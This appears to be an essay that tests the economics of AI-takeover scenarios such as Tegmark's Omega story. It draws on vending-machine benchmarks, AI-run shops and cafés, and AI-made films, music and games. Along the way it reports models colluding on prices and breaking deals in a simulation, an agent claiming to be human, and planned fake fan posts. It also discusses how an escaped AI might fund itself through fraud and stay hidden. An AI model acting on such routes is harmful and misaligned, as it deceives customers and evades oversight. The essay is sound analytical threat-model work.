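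Clients are posting fewer of the easiest projects as they use AI themselves. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the median project in the Remote Labor Index. According to Huxiu, entry-level projects on the site fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the market as a whole. Vollna's count for 2025 shows writing projects down by 32 percent and translation projects down by 20 percent.

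Demand is growing for work that involves AI, but the evidence on pay is mixed. Huxiu reports that Upwork had 90 percent more contracts for generative AI and creative production in early 2026 than a year before, and that the average contract paid 13 percent less. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. These findings cover different groups of projects, so they can both be true. The better-paid work may be harder for a new account to win. Nearly half of the AI-related projects in IT and networking require expert-level experience, which an AI using a false name would have to invent or steal.

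## Can an AI agent run a profitable business on its own?

Unlike a freelancer, whose client defines the job, someone who runs a business has to decide what to sell, find customers, set prices, pay suppliers and notice when something is losing money, and keep doing so for months. The Omegas make most of their money by running businesses, although people own their companies and sign the papers.

Most of the evidence on whether an AI agent can run a business comes from Andon Labs, a startup founded in 2023 that tests agents with real tools and real money. It has built a simulated business and has put agents in charge of real shops, where people do the physical work. A few hobbyists have tried something closer to the takeover stories by giving an agent a little money and telling it to pay its own running costs from what it earns. The simulation allows a fair comparison because every model is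 tested on the same simulated year, but its customers are software. The shops have real customers, but it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the human helpers. The hobbyists' experiments involve the fewest helpers, but they are tiny, and the hobbyists publish the results themselves.

### A simulated year

*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes an Andon Labs benchmark in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after ten missed payments. It finds products by searching the internet, bargains with suppliers by email and keeps the machine stocked. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

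The fee comes to only $730 a year, so staying solvent depends mainly on the suppliers. Some ask unreasonable prices, and others don't honor the deal they offered. Goods arrive late or not at all, customers demand refunds, and the agent can't reverse a payment. The agent also has to remember what it has learned. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, but the agent can see only 69,000 tokens at a time, about a thousandth of the total. It relies on its own notes and reminders for anything older.

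The agent's instructions also set a price of $100 per million tokens it produces. At that price, a year's work costs $6,000 to $10,000. The ten-trillion-parameter model described earlier could produce as many tokens on rented H100s for about $1,400 to $2,300, so the charge is high. But a business run by an AI has to pay for the AI, and many claims about AI income leave out that cost.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, and Epoch AI concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled person could. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because Opus 5 was competing with vending machines run by GPT-5.6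 Sol and Kimi K3.

The three models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they soon began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it. Price fixing between real competitors is illegal in the United States, so some of the money in this version may come from deals a lawful business couldn't make.

Opus 5 multiplied its starting money by 22 in a year, even though the market was designed to cheat it. Its money doubled about every 81 days on average, whereas the Omegas' money doubles every eight hours over their first weekend.

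### Claude's shop in the office

Real customers were harder to deal with than simulated ones. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom, set up with Andon Labs and run by a version of Claude called Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius lost money. It quoted low prices without checking its costs, gave discounts indiscriminately, and let staff talk it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

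For the second phase, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but they were realistic.

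The business largely stopped having weeks with a loss and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same months, so nobody can say how much a better model alone would have helped. Customers also behaved differently, because staff grew tired of pressing Claudius for bargains.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price instead of part of it. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message it gave the shop's revenue so far as $2,649.20 and its target as $15,000, but miscalculated the difference by $64. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its manager. Cash was a poor check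 on Claudius because the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

Claudius remained easy to fool. It nearly agreed to an onion contract that a 1958 law forbids, and it offered someone a security guard job below the minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, they persuaded the AI to give away all its stock and the shop went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If an AI this gullible sold to strangers instead of office colleagues, who will tolerate its mistakes, it would attract people looking for free goods.

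Besides carrying boxes, people had to approve every purchase, because Claudius had no access to a payment system. Staff also stepped in when it got into trouble with customers. Andon Labs had similar machines in the offices of several AI companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales before costs, about $2,000 a machine. The agents paid Andon Labs a fee for help with ordering or restocking.

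### A gift shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs then tried a business open to the public. It gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised for staff and interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Rent for the full lease comes to $270,000, and rent alone would use up the $100,000 in about 13 months.

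A New York Times report that month, carried by The Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), describes empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and far too many candles. In September, Slashdot covered a later visit by SFGate under the headline "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

The shop's bank balance reportedly fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. Yet Axel Backlund, one of the shop's two founders, says in ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* that Luna "is making a profit". The balance doesn't support this for the business as a whole, but he may have meant that the goods sold for more than they cost, which can be true of a shop that loses money after paying rent.

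The lab probably paid some of the shop's bills separately, which would make the true loss larger than $38,814. That figure is close to five months' rent ($37,500). If Luna paid the rent from this account, its sales must have covered nearly everything else, including wages, stock and decoration, which would be surprising for a shop with few customers.

Luna showed the same weakness in managing its staff that Claudius showed in pricing. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and did nothing for months until the lab told it to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee, and people at the lab did so. In July, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue". It was running on Claude Fable 5 by then, so the problem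 isn't confined to old models. Anthropic suspects that Claudius made many of its mistakes because training it to be helpful made it behave like a friend instead of a trader. Such training could also explain Luna's mistakes.

### A café in Stockholm

Mona, the agent in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, initially ran on Google's Gemini and started with a budget of just over $21,000. It arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for serving food and hired two baristas. In the first two weeks, the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,660, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). More than a quarter of that came from two deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Mona negotiated both deals competently, but a café can't expect to make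 sales like these every fortnight.

Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and ten deliveries from one supplier within 48 hours. As of May, the café had made over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. The New Indian Express' *The barista is human* notes that much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs, so there was still some hope that the business would stabilize.

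The AI agent Mona hadn't made its café profitable by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days bring fewer than ten purchases. Even at $10 each, ten purchases would bring in only $100 a day, compared with an average of $333 in the first two weeks. On many of those slow days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café earns, leaving nothing for coffee, wages or rent.

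One reason for the fall is that Mona stopped selling fresh food. In the summer it stopped ordering pastries altogether because some were going to waste. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that by November the only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, and that groups of office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for something to eat and left. Andon Labs had meanwhile moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI.

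Some waste is normal in a profitable café. If a bun costs $1 and sells for $4, ordering one more is worthwhile whenever the chance of selling it is above 25 percent, so the most profitable order will often leave a few buns unsold. The extra bun is worth even more because its buyer may also buy a coffee. Mona reduced the cost of thrown-away pastries, which it could see in its records, but ignored the customers it lost, who left no record. Seymour Cash had made a similar mistake when it cut discounts while handing out refunds.

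These shops don't prove that an AI can't manage a business. New shops run by people often lose money in their first year too, and Andon Labs has no matching shop with a human manager. Luna and Mona also had to sell ordinary goods at a fixed address, which an AI free to choose would probably avoid. But some of their mistakes, such as forgetting a policy or cutting costs in a way that drives customers away, would hurt an online business too.

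### Living on its own income

An agent that pays for its own computing faces a stricter test than Luna, because it has to stop when the money runs out. Automaton, an open-source project, is built around this rule. Pip, an agent on a platform called iLands, reportedly took in about $70 in its first 48 hours of sales. But those sales followed press coverage and spanned only two days, so they are a poor guide to its sales over the next two months.

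Running Unattended, which began in late September 2026, has a clearer goal. An AI called Tally has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000 in revenue. The project's website, *A business with nobody at the desk*, has a log of Tally's decisions and finances. A person set up the accounts, including the banking that an AI can't legally do, and supplied a prepaid card. Tally chooses what to sell and how to find customers, and works in scheduled sessions a few times a day. It may not invent reviews, send spam or pretend that a human runs the business.

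Tally decided to sell a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. It needs 257 sales to reach $10,000. If, for illustration, one visitor in fifty bought a copy, it would need almost 13,000 visitors. On its second day, it had 24 visitors and no sales. That is far too early to judge the plan, since the 60 days run until late November. But Tally had already found another AI that was selling similar kits and had earned nothing after about 200 days.

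Even complete success would be slow by the standards of Tegmark's story. Turning $100 into $10,000 of revenue in 60 days is a hundredfold gain, or a doubling every nine days.

Tally's accounts also omit the cost of computing. It recorded spending of $0 after two days of writing, posting and revising its guide, but someone else must have paid for the computing it used. The experiment therefore tests whether an AI can find customers with very little money, but not yet whether it can support itself.

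### Six questions about an earning claim

Headlines about AIs earning money often describe very different achievements. The table uses six questions to compare Andon Market, which has a lot of capital and human help, with Running Unattended, which has very little of either.

| Question | Andon Market | Running Unattended (after two days) |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the capital, accounts and legal identity? | Andon Labs, which also holds the lease and employs the staff | The owner, with $100 on a prepaid card |
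| Who found the customers? | The shop's street and news coverage brought people in; Luna chose what to offer them | Tally tried, through social media and a directory of startups |
| Did publicity make the sales? | Probably many of the early ones | No sales yet, but the product is a guide to the experiment itself |
| Do the accounts include the running costs? | Unclear for wages, rent and the AI | Not the cost of the AI |
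| Does anyone report the failures? | Yes, including the months of lateness | Yes, in a public log |
| Would more copies earn more? | Only with another shop and more staff | Probably little, since they would compete for the same readers |

The question about publicity matters because novelty wears off. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days into the shop's life, Luna observed that "the novelty brings people in once". The café's sales fell, which fits that remark, although the empty food counter could explain much of the fall. An AI trying to grow in secret couldn't use this kind of publicity, which attracts customers by revealing that an AI is in charge.

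Both projects report their failures well, which makes them more useful than a success story alone. Thousands of people could each let an agent try to make money, and those whose agents failed would have little reason to publicize it. If one agent in a hundred had a lucky week, a thousand attempts would produce ten impressive stories, and readers would learn almost nothing about the other 990.

On the first question, the Omegas differ from an AI acting alone because their shell companies hold the accounts and leases. Sable would have to find people willing to sign for it, or deceive others about who they were working for. In some scenarios, the AI relies on theft or fraud instead, so it doesn't need satisfied customers, but victims and the police then have a reason to look for it.

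How much a successful business would matter to a takeover depends on whether income grows with the number of copies. An escaped AI could start a thousand copies of a good shopkeeper within days, if it had the chips, but each copy would need customers. Opus 5 made a profit of about $29 a day in the simulation. At that rate, it would take 34,000 vending machines to earn the Omegas' $1 million a day. At the profit estimated for a strong human strategy, it would still take about 5,800, and somebody would have to find a place for each machine and stock it.

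Better models may well fix the forgetfulness and the excessive kindness, perhaps soon, given how quickly Claudius improved. But customers' spending would still set the minimum number of machines. A business that sells a digital product, such as a film or song, can sell a million copies without more shelves and staff, but it still has to find the buyers.

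## Could it make and sell films, games or music cheaply and at scale?

One popular film could earn more than thousands of vending machines, and the Omega Team's media company depends on this. Prometheus has to make animated series for very little money and attract millions of paying viewers within weeks. AI can already make a film on roughly the Omegas' budget, but finding people to pay for it has been much harder.

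### What an AI-made film costs

Prometheus's first film uses up most of $1 million in cloud computing. According to Hindustan Times' *This Cannes Film Cost $500,000 to Make. $400,000 Was AI Compute Costs*, a real startup, Higgsfield AI, says it spent $500,000 on Hell Grind, a 95-minute action film, with four-fifths of the money going on compute. Its staff wrote instructions averaging 3,000 words, and video models turned each one into about 15 seconds of footage. Most of the footage was useless, for example because the hero's eye twitched or the camera stopped too early. The first 25 minutes needed 16,181 clips for 253 finished shots, or about 64 clips per shot.

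These figures give a rough price for AI video. The compute for a film costs:

price per generated second × length of the film in seconds × seconds generated for each second used

The 16,181 clips add up to 67 hours of footage for 25 minutes of film, or 162 seconds generated for each second used. If the rest of the film needed as many attempts, Higgsfield generated 256 hours of footage in all and paid about 43 cents per second generated. The table applies that price to a 90-minute film, which lasts 5,400 seconds.

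| Seconds generated for each second used | Compute for a 90-minute film |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2,300 |
| 10 | $23,000 |
| 162 (Hell Grind) | $380,000 |
| 430 | $1 million |

Nearly all of the cost comes from failed attempts, so more reliable models would make films far cheaper even if the price per second stayed the same.

These figures come from Higgsfield, which made the film to advertise its tools. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* points out that Hell Grind premiered at a side event near the Cannes Film Festival, not at the festival itself, as headlines claimed. That makes the company's other claims harder to trust. But even if the film cost twice what Higgsfield says, that would be about what the Omegas spend.

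People still chose the shots. Higgsfield's team of 15 reportedly took two weeks. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Ian Dean, 2026) describes a short film that took one person 242 hours, or about four and a half minutes per generated shot. Prometheus would do this work itself. At its rate of about a minute per two-hour film, it could look through all 256 hours of Hell Grind's footage in about two hours.

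Unlike today's video models, Prometheus uses ray tracing, which calculates how light travels through a 3D scene. It reuses the same digital characters in every shot, so their faces don't change. But it has to build the characters and scenes first, and 3D modelling is one of the skills that agents in the Remote Labor Index lacked. A system that had mastered this skill could plausibly finish a film by Sunday night for $1 million.

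Other recent AI-made features have taken much more human work.

| Film | Cost | People | Time | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hell Grind | $500,000 | 15 | Two weeks | Side event at Cannes, May 2026 |
| Odysseus: The Fall | No figure | Almost entirely one | No figure | September 2026 |
| Sanxingdui: Future Past | $1.5 million or more | Nearly 100 | Two years | Chinese cinemas, October 2026 |
| Gods Don't Give Gifts | No figure | About 31 | One year | One Los Angeles cinema, December 2026 |
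| Critterz | Under $30 million | 15 | Nine months (planned) | Planned for early 2027 |

AI generated every image in Gods Don't Give Gifts, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026), but the voices and music are human. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. If all 31 people worked those hours for the full year, they put in about 97,000 hours. Hell Grind's team would have put in 1,800 hours at 60 hours a week.

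The animated feature Critterz has a budget of under $30 million, compared with $100 million to $200 million for many animated films (eWeek, *Hollywood's Latest AI Experiment*). Its co-producer James Richardson says that 15 people are doing in nine months what would have taken 300 people three years, which would cut the work from 900 person-years to about 11. But the film missed its planned debut at Cannes because OpenAI shut down Sora, the video generator it was meant to showcase (Bloomberg, *AI Film 'Critterz' Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI*, 2026). Sora was reportedly losing millions of dollars a day (Landymore, *OpenAI's Attempt at an AI-Generated Pixar-Style Movie Is in Shambles*), so film-makers may not always pay the full cost of producing AI video. An AI running its own video model would have to pay that full cost, but nobody could withdraw the tool halfway through a film.

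### An almost empty cinema

*Sanxingdui: Future Past* was the first fully AI-made feature to reach Chinese cinemas. On its opening day, it had 2.8 percent of the country's screenings and filled 1.1 percent of the seats, or about one viewer per screening, according to City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences*. It took 1.8 million yuan ($270,000) in three weeks. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) puts its cost at $1.5 million, while Freedom Bunker's *China's First Fully AI-Generated Feature Film Flops At Box Office* (2026) mentions tens of millions of yuan, which would be at least $3 million. Either way, ticket sales were less than a fifth of the cost. BGR's *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* reports that nearly 100 people worked on it over two years.

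Some viewers praised the images and music, but others complained that characters changed appearance, lips didn't match the words and the story was disjointed. The producers had reportedly generated the sequences first, then invented a plot to connect them. A better script might have helped. The film also had no stars and opened at a quiet time, in a year when Chinese box office receipts had fallen by nearly 30 percent.

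Chinese audiences paid 64 million yuan (about $9.6 million) to see Niu Lai, a crude animation that a mother and son made over five years for less than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). Cheap production can bring an enormous return, but people went because they had heard about the mother and son, and low cost alone would not have attracted them. The film also earned less in total than the Omegas earn in a single day by the end of their first month.

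Odysseus: The Fall, a two-and-a-half-hour film that one man wrote, directed and scored, drew sharp criticism, according to gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026). Gods Don't Give Gifts will be a better commercial test when it opens widely on 22 January 2027. Its director, Zack London, already has an audience of over 1.5 million Instagram followers.

AI does better in microdramas, the very short serials that people watch on their phones. Over 90 percent of the 430,000 released in China between January and August 2026 contained AI-generated material, or about 1,600 a day. Freedom Bunker describes the sector as worth billions of yuan, but that money is split among many titles. If 430,000 titles shared 10 billion yuan equally, each would get about $3,500. Sanxingdui may face another difficulty. A publicist for a Chinese cinema chain suggested that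 viewers who watch AI animation for free may hesitate to buy a ticket.

### The audience the Omegas need

A customer who buys one 49-cent episode every day spends about $15 a month. To earn what it does in the story, the team would need about 20 million such customers after one month and 204 million after three. At 45 minutes an episode, those 204 million customers would watch 153 million hours a day.

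Audiences of that size exist. Netflix customers watched about 94 billion hours in each half of 2024, or over 500 million hours a day, and the Omegas need about 30 percent of that. But Netflix began streaming in 2007 and its revenue did not average more than $100 million a day until 2024, while the Omegas reach that level in three months with a previously unknown site.

Their price is also less of an advantage than it seems. At 49 cents for 45 minutes, they cost 65 cents an hour, while Netflix took in about 21 cents for each hour its customers watched in 2024. Free first episodes and discounts reduce the difference, but people who watch a lot would still pay more per hour than on Netflix.

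The team relies partly on heavy advertising, which it can afford because its episodes cost so little to make. If income grows steadily from $10 million to $100 million a day over two months, it totals about $2.4 billion. The site gains 184 million daily customers in that time, so the team could spend up to $13 to win each one, which is workable if the episodes are good enough to keep people watching.

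It would stop working if rivals had similar tools. Suppose a new customer spends about $20 on 40 episodes before losing interest. Every studio that can make episodes as cheaply would also expect to earn about $20 from that customer, and could bid nearly that much for the same advertising space. Most of the money saved on production would then go to whoever sells the advertising. Making more series wouldn't help, since viewers have limited free time and a company's new series would compete with its own old ones as well as with everyone else's.

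Rivals will probably have the tools, because companies like Higgsfield sell them. Higgsfield's annualized revenue passed $400 million in May 2026, or $1.1 million a day, about what the Omegas make from microtasks. It earns this by letting other people make videos with its software, which the Omegas can't do because they need secrecy.

### Half of the new music, few of the listeners

Music is further along than film. In April 2025, the French streaming service Deezer received about 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day, or 18 percent of its uploads, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. By October 2026, the number was nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer.

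Much of that listening is fake. Fraudsters upload tracks and use bots to play them to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If 85 percent are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI music make up only 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

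More tracks don't bring in more money overall. Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay musicians according to their share of total streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. If a service with Deezer's listening pattern paid out $1 billion this way and excluded fake plays, AI tracks would receive between $1.6 million and $4.9 million. Deezer had detected 42 million AI tracks by August, so the average one would earn between 4 and 12 cents. A few popular tracks would earn far more, and most would earn nothing.

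AI tracks get a low share of listening partly because Deezer labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. They might do better on a service without such rules. But any company that controls what its users see can make the same choice, so a newcomer can't count on free recommendations.

An AI willing to commit fraud could also fake plays of its songs. But fake plays take money from a limited pool, so every honest musician and label has a reason to want them caught. Deezer doesn't pay for the fraudulent streams it detects. It also removes AI tracks that people have used for fraud or that have gone six months without a play, according to Punto Informatico's *Deezer premiata per la lotta alla musica AI*. Some fraud presumably goes undetected, but an AI that relied on it for income would face a growing risk of discovery.

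### A hit game in a week

Before turning to films, the Omegas hoped to make $250 million in a week from a single computer game. For comparison, the Nautilus text cites The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim, which it says grossed over $400 million in its first week in 2011. Rockstar Games estimates in *Grand Theft Auto VI Shatters Entertainment Box Office Records* (2026) that the game's retail sales had reached $3.79 billion by the end of its first day, about 15 times what the Omegas wanted in a week.

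International Business Times' *GTA 6 Sales Smash Records With $3.79 Billion on Day One* notes that stores and console makers keep part of this money and that the total may include advance orders. If stores kept 30 percent of $250 million in sales, the Omegas would receive $175 million, still an excellent return on $1 million of computing. At $80 a copy, those sales would take only 3.1 million buyers.

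The difficulty is getting those buyers in the first week. Grand Theft Auto VI took more than eight years to develop, at a company that now employs over 4,700 people, according to Asianet Newsable's *TTWO Stock Gains As Grand Theft Auto VI Retail Sales Touch $3.8B*. The series had already sold nearly 480 million copies, and players had waited 13 years for a new game. They bought 32.5 million copies before release because they knew the earlier games. Skyrim was also the fifth in its series. Prometheus might replace the years of programming with a day's computing, but the team would have no earlier games to earn players' trust. The team planned to have Prometheus pose as human fans and praise the game online, which might attract attention cheaply as long as nobody noticed the fans were fake.

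The Omegas also planned a suite of other games each day and expected to earn $10 billion before long, which would take 40 games as successful as the first. One such success a day would bring in $91 billion a year, or about 24 launch days like Grand Theft Auto VI's. Players' time would also become a limit. Someone who plays ten hours a week needs five weeks to finish a 50-hour game, and at one game a day the team would release 35 more in that time. If each game needed 3.1 million buyers who weren't busy with another one, those 35 would need almost 110 million players.

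### What if its work were much better?

A system far better than human film-makers wouldn't have to compete on price. In Tegmark's story, many viewers find its characters and plots cleverer than those in Hollywood's most expensive productions. Rivals with ordinary AI couldn't match that quality. Viewers' limited time would then hurt other producers more than the Omegas, because people would give up other entertainment to watch the Omegas' series. This is a good reply to the argument about falling prices, but its success depends on how good the work is and whether audiences notice.

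Music offers some evidence that it could. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 9,000 people heard two AI songs and one real one in a blind test, and only 3 percent could tell which were which. If they had to label all three, random guessing would have succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, so many people seem to have a wrong idea of what AI music sounds like. People also listen to it without knowing. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 57 percent of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries. In that year's survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none.

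AI music that sounds as good as human music is still far from being so much better that millions of people switch to it. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says in The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* that people replay AI songs they like but feel "much less attachment to AI artists". Attachment makes people come back for the next album or series. The evidence for feature films is weaker still, since viewers of Sanxingdui complained about faults that a competent human crew would avoid.

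Some of the resistance might disappear if audiences didn't know that AI was involved. The Omegas claim to buy their series from independent producers in remote places, and they hire real screenwriters as cover. They could also invent a family like the one behind Niu Lai, though reporters would want to meet the family. Software might expose them too. Deezer's detector recognizes tracks from well-known music generators, and the company says it can increasingly recognize tracks from others. A secret generator could escape notice for a while, but many people would try to work out how a site with 200 million daily customers made its series.

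To grow on Tegmark's schedule without much advertising, the site would need each customer to bring in another every 18 days for two months, with nobody leaving. A superb series might spread like that. The film Niu Lai became popular largely through social media, so a work can find a large audience without an expensive campaign, but the Omegas would need to repeat that success with dozens of series in every major language. If their audience grew a tenth as fast, they would take 20 months to get from $10 million to $100 million a day. That would still be extraordinarily fast for a new media company, but competitors and journalists would have well over a year to investigate.
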